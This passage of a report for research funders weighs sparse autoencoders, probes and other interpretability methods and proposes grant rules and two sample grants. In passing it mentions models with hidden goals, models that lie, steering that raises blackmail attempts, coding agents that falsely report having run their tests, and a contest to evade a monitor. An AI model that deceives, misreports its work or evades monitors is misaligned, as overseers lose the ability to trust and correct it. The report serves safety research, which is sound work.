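Peng and colleagues think part of the reason is that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe that uses it starts at a disadvantage. Smith and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Even a probe that used the whole reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data than one that used the original activations.

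#### Finding things nobody was looking for

In all these failures, the researchers had named the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are much better at discovering concepts that nobody has named. For example, researchers can train one on news headlines and test which of its features predict the number of clicks.

Smith and colleagues had a small success of this kind during their test. One of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, as all the harmful examples were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. The researchers removed such clues from the data, which probably helped the ordinary probe too and made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could uncover similar faults, so even here the advantage of autoencoders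 may be small.

The features for familiar people and places are a better example. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across them while using autoencoders to study why models invent facts. Steering a model with these features made it invent facts about subjects it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or refuse simple questions it could have answered. The researchers had not searched for features that affect refusals, so the result is good evidence that the autoencoder had found something the model uses.

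#### Google DeepMind's decision and the position in late 2026

In 2025 Google DeepMind's team reduced its basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues write that their probing results alone would not have justified this. They were more worried by the shortage of good results anywhere, because if autoencoders were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find cases where they beat simple methods. They thought the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders, but they kept using them to investigate puzzling behaviour. They said they would return to the basic research if they saw an important and tractable question or substantial progress on the method's main flaws.

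The Matryoshka autoencoder looked promising because it seemed to reduce absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with S does not activate on "short". The design still had a larger flaw, however, and was later among the three designs that recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues described autoencoders as a standard tool with systematic faults. Better reconstruction still doesn't reliably improve results on tasks. When researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, the two versions often share fewer than half their features, although broader groups of features are more stable.

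Anthropic still uses autoencoders in safety investigations. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) mentions two practical problems, that even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations and that many features describe syntax or particular words. An experimental version averages the activations over a whole turn of conversation. A judge model preferred its features 77 per cent of the time for describing a turn completely. But they identified the right turn among ten 74 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent for ordinary features.

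A newer method may do better at the discovery task that autoencoders were best at. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how Anthropic trains activation verbalisers like the one it used on Claude Mythos Preview. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the verbaliser's description, which counts as good if the rebuilt activation is accurate. In Anthropic's test on the hidden-goal audit, an auditor using this method without the training data found the goal in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent using other tools, including sparse autoencoders. The method is expensive, though, and still fails in most attempts.

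Researchers are still working on sparse autoencoders, the older method. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes sparse coding as a more consistent way to discover concepts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes tests with five random starting points and uses randomly chosen features and ordinary probes as baselines. A funder can reasonably expect every new proposal on autoencoders to include comparisons like these.

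### Gao's case for internal measures

Gao accepts that a field needs good feedback but thinks ambitious interpretability already has it. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use less strict ones and can make progress by moving to stricter ones. Gao expects them to find flaws in each measure and replace it, as researchers who build more capable models have done without an agreed definition of intelligence. Gao thinks the obstacle is social, because a circuit that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than an older one, so few people want to write that paper. A funder could help by paying for the work.

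Gao's main example of progress is the drop in circuit size from more than two dozen attention heads in a 2022 circuit to about half a dozen channels and neurons in OpenAI's sparse models. The 2022 circuit explains how GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its heads have over 1,500 channels in all, and it leaves out the network's other main components. OpenAI's circuit for closing quotation marks uses two neurons and two attention channels, connected through five channels of the model's main stream.

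The newer circuits also pass a slightly harder test. To check whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace everything outside it with its average value. In 2022 they averaged over examples of the same task, so the average could still carry hints, such as that the next word is a name. The newer work averages over ordinary training text, which removes most of those hints. Gao notes that this test is still weaker than the strictest one available, and that randomly chosen neurons from the sparse models are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

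OpenAI trained its models to have simple circuits, so part of the improvement is in the models, not in researchers' ability to explain a given model. Gao guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models. Finding an equally small and faithful circuit in an ordinary model would test that guess directly, so it would be a good milestone for a grant.

Stricter measures show that researchers have room to improve, as autoencoder researchers did, but not that the improvement will be useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that ambitious work should be judged like all other work, by its results on tasks. A long project can use both kinds of measure. The internal one can guide the work from month to month, as long as somebody regularly checks that a better score lets people do or predict something they couldn't before.

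### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

Some critics expect task scores to become the only measure of progress. Projects that look inside a model need extra money for access, computing power and specialist staff, but funders would compare them with black-box methods that have none of these costs. Funders would keep the projects that beat a baseline, whether or not anyone learned how models work. A discovery about the model that didn't improve a score would not count as progress.

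Google DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can test understanding itself. One of its examples is a project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, who wanted to know what a model learns when its developer trains it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and found that the two mostly predicted the same next word. The predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was also quite good at correcting itself.

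Earlier evidence suggested that training a reasoning model had mostly taught it when to use abilities the base model already had. To test this, the researchers had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. It served as a proxy task because it tested a prediction that could have been wrong, even though nobody needs such a hybrid as a product.

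The team also requires a new method to beat the alternatives, whereas a new explanation has to make a correct prediction that isn't obvious. Venhoff and Arcuschin therefore did not have to show that their way of comparing models was the best one.

This answers the criticism only if funders apply both standards. A panel that ranks theories and monitors together by how many lies they catch will end up funding monitors. For an explanation, a fairer baseline is what people could have predicted without it. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation in this way:

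usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people predict a model's behaviour correctly 70 per cent of the time with the explanation and 68 per cent without it, the explanation has added very little, however convincing it sounds.

### Rules for short studies and long grants

Google DeepMind's team limits exploration to two weeks, and asks researchers to set the limit beforehand and discuss the results with somebody outside the project. If they reach the limit without finding a task that would test their ideas, they may extend it once, again for a fixed time. Every few days, they should ask themselves what the main idea is. The team allows more time where experiments are slow, as in the design of new kinds of model.

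The final test should not depend on interpretability's own concepts. The claim that a feature "represents being tested" is weak evidence because it relies on somebody's label. It is better to predict that steering with a certain vector will make the model attempt blackmail more often, because anyone can count the attempts.

| Rule | In a two-week study | In a three-year grant |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Two weeks, with one fixed extension | A limit on each approach, with freedom to try another |
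| Falsifiable prediction | One, in writing, before the final experiment | A large set each year, including predictions about new models |
| Comparison with baselines | A few days of prompting, steering and probing before anything else | For a tool, a final comparison agreed at the start; for a theory, predictions made without it |
| Blinded contest | Only with models that another group has already prepared | A new contest, run by people outside the team |
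| Repeats from new random starting points | The main result | Every result that later work depends on |

A blinded contest is usually too much work for a short study, because another team has to plant the faults and keep them secret. Repeat runs are often feasible. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each autoencoder, so five repeats would take two and a half days.

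Early comparisons with baselines can harm work under a long grant. Schmidt Sciences asks that tools in its pilot beat methods that have no access to a model's weights, which is reasonable for tools that are nearly ready for use. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older debate between researchers, one participant argued for supporting promising methods before they are competitive, much as governments subsidise new industries, but still insisted on an eventual comparison. A grant can take this approach if the funder and the team agree at the start on the baseline and the date of the comparison.

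### Signs of trouble

Researchers who concentrate on one proxy task may learn its quirks instead of solving the problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lies carefully. The warning sign is a score that keeps rising on the original test but not on a new version written by someone else. The funder should therefore pay for the new version at the start and withhold it from the researchers.

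Exploratory research may have no score for measuring progress. A team can keep reporting interesting observations without making a prediction that could fail, and keep postponing the date for choosing a test. Missing that date once is normal, but after a second miss, a funder should ask the team to choose a different approach to the question.

Some proposals mention deception or catastrophe in the introduction and then describe experiments that have no connection with either. A reviewer can ask which experiments would have been different without the introduction. If none would, the applicant should resubmit the project as research for understanding, where it may be perfectly good. Success on a task does not show that a project is relevant to safety because, as Google DeepMind's team points out, tasks help researchers reach true conclusions, but those conclusions may still be unimportant.

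Partial explanations create false confidence when they leave out the part that matters. In GPT-2 Small, one attention head seems to stop the model from repeating earlier words. According to a participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a broad description of what the head does accounted for 77 per cent of its effect, but a more specific explanation accounted for only 30 to 40 per cent. A report that gave only the first figure would make the head seem almost fully understood.

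An explanation that covers 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance might cover nothing that makes it more dangerous than older models, because most of the score comes from grammar and common knowledge, which those models also had. Another participant estimated that an explanation covering less than about 98 per cent would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. A defender of the research replied that the important differences probably lie in a few places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails. If so, researchers should measure their explanations there rather than on average text.

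Explanations in fluent English carry the same danger. When an activation verbaliser invents details of a transcript, anyone can check them against the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

A funder can also be too strict and end slow work too soon. Suppose a sound project has a 20 per cent chance of showing a clear result in any two-week period. A strict two-week limit would end 80 per cent of such projects, and allowing a second two weeks would still end 64 per cent. A six-month limit would end about 5 per cent. Short limits suit researchers who have many ideas they can test quickly. For slower work, the funder should ask the applicant when the first informative result could arrive and set the first review after that date. If a programme's reviews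 end nearly all its long projects and hardly any short ones, the reviews probably come too early.

### Two sample grants

In the first sample grant, which is for assurance, the team will build a monitor that detects when AI coding agents falsely report having run their tests. The second is for understanding and continues the work on reasoning models. Its team will study, for a range of abilities, whether training teaches a model something new or only when to use what it already has. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real funder would agree on them with the applicants.

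| | Assurance: a monitor for false reports | Understanding: what reasoning training teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 18 months | Three years |
| First milestone | Month 3: 300 false reports that arose naturally, with labels checked by two people | Month 9: the original finding repeated in three families of open models |
| Main test | Month 8: false reports caught by the probe and a transcript monitor together, compared with the transcript monitor alone | Months 12 and 24: 100 written predictions about models the team has not examined, compared with outsiders' predictions |
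| Later test | Month 14: a contest in which another team tries to evade the monitor | Month 30: a second group repeats the main result from the published description |
| Final result | A trial on a model released after the grant began | An account of which findings held for new models and which did not |
| Stopping rule | Stop if the gain is below 5 percentage points after one two-month extension | Stop after two failed tests in a row, unless a revised theory makes different predictions |

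In the assurance grant, both systems have to produce the same number of false alarms, because otherwise the pair could catch more false reports by raising more alarms. If the pair catches every false report the other system catches, plus 30 more of the 300, the gain is 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 7 to 14. If the gain were only 2 points, it would not justify access to activations for most operators, and the team would publish the result and the data and return the unspent money.

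The understanding grant does not require the team to improve a monitor or beat another method. Outsiders make predictions from the same transcripts as the team but without seeing its theory, so their predictions are a fair baseline. A larger number of predictions makes it easier to tell a real difference from luck. If the team got 28 out of 40 right and the outsiders got 20, the difference could be luck, but 70 out of 100 against 50 would be hard to explain that way.

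The team may change its methods at any time without asking, and may change its theory if it records the new predictions before testing them. One failed test leads to a discussion with two outside researchers but no loss of funding. If a second failure ends the grant, the funder pays salaries for another six months so the researchers can write up what failed and look for other work.
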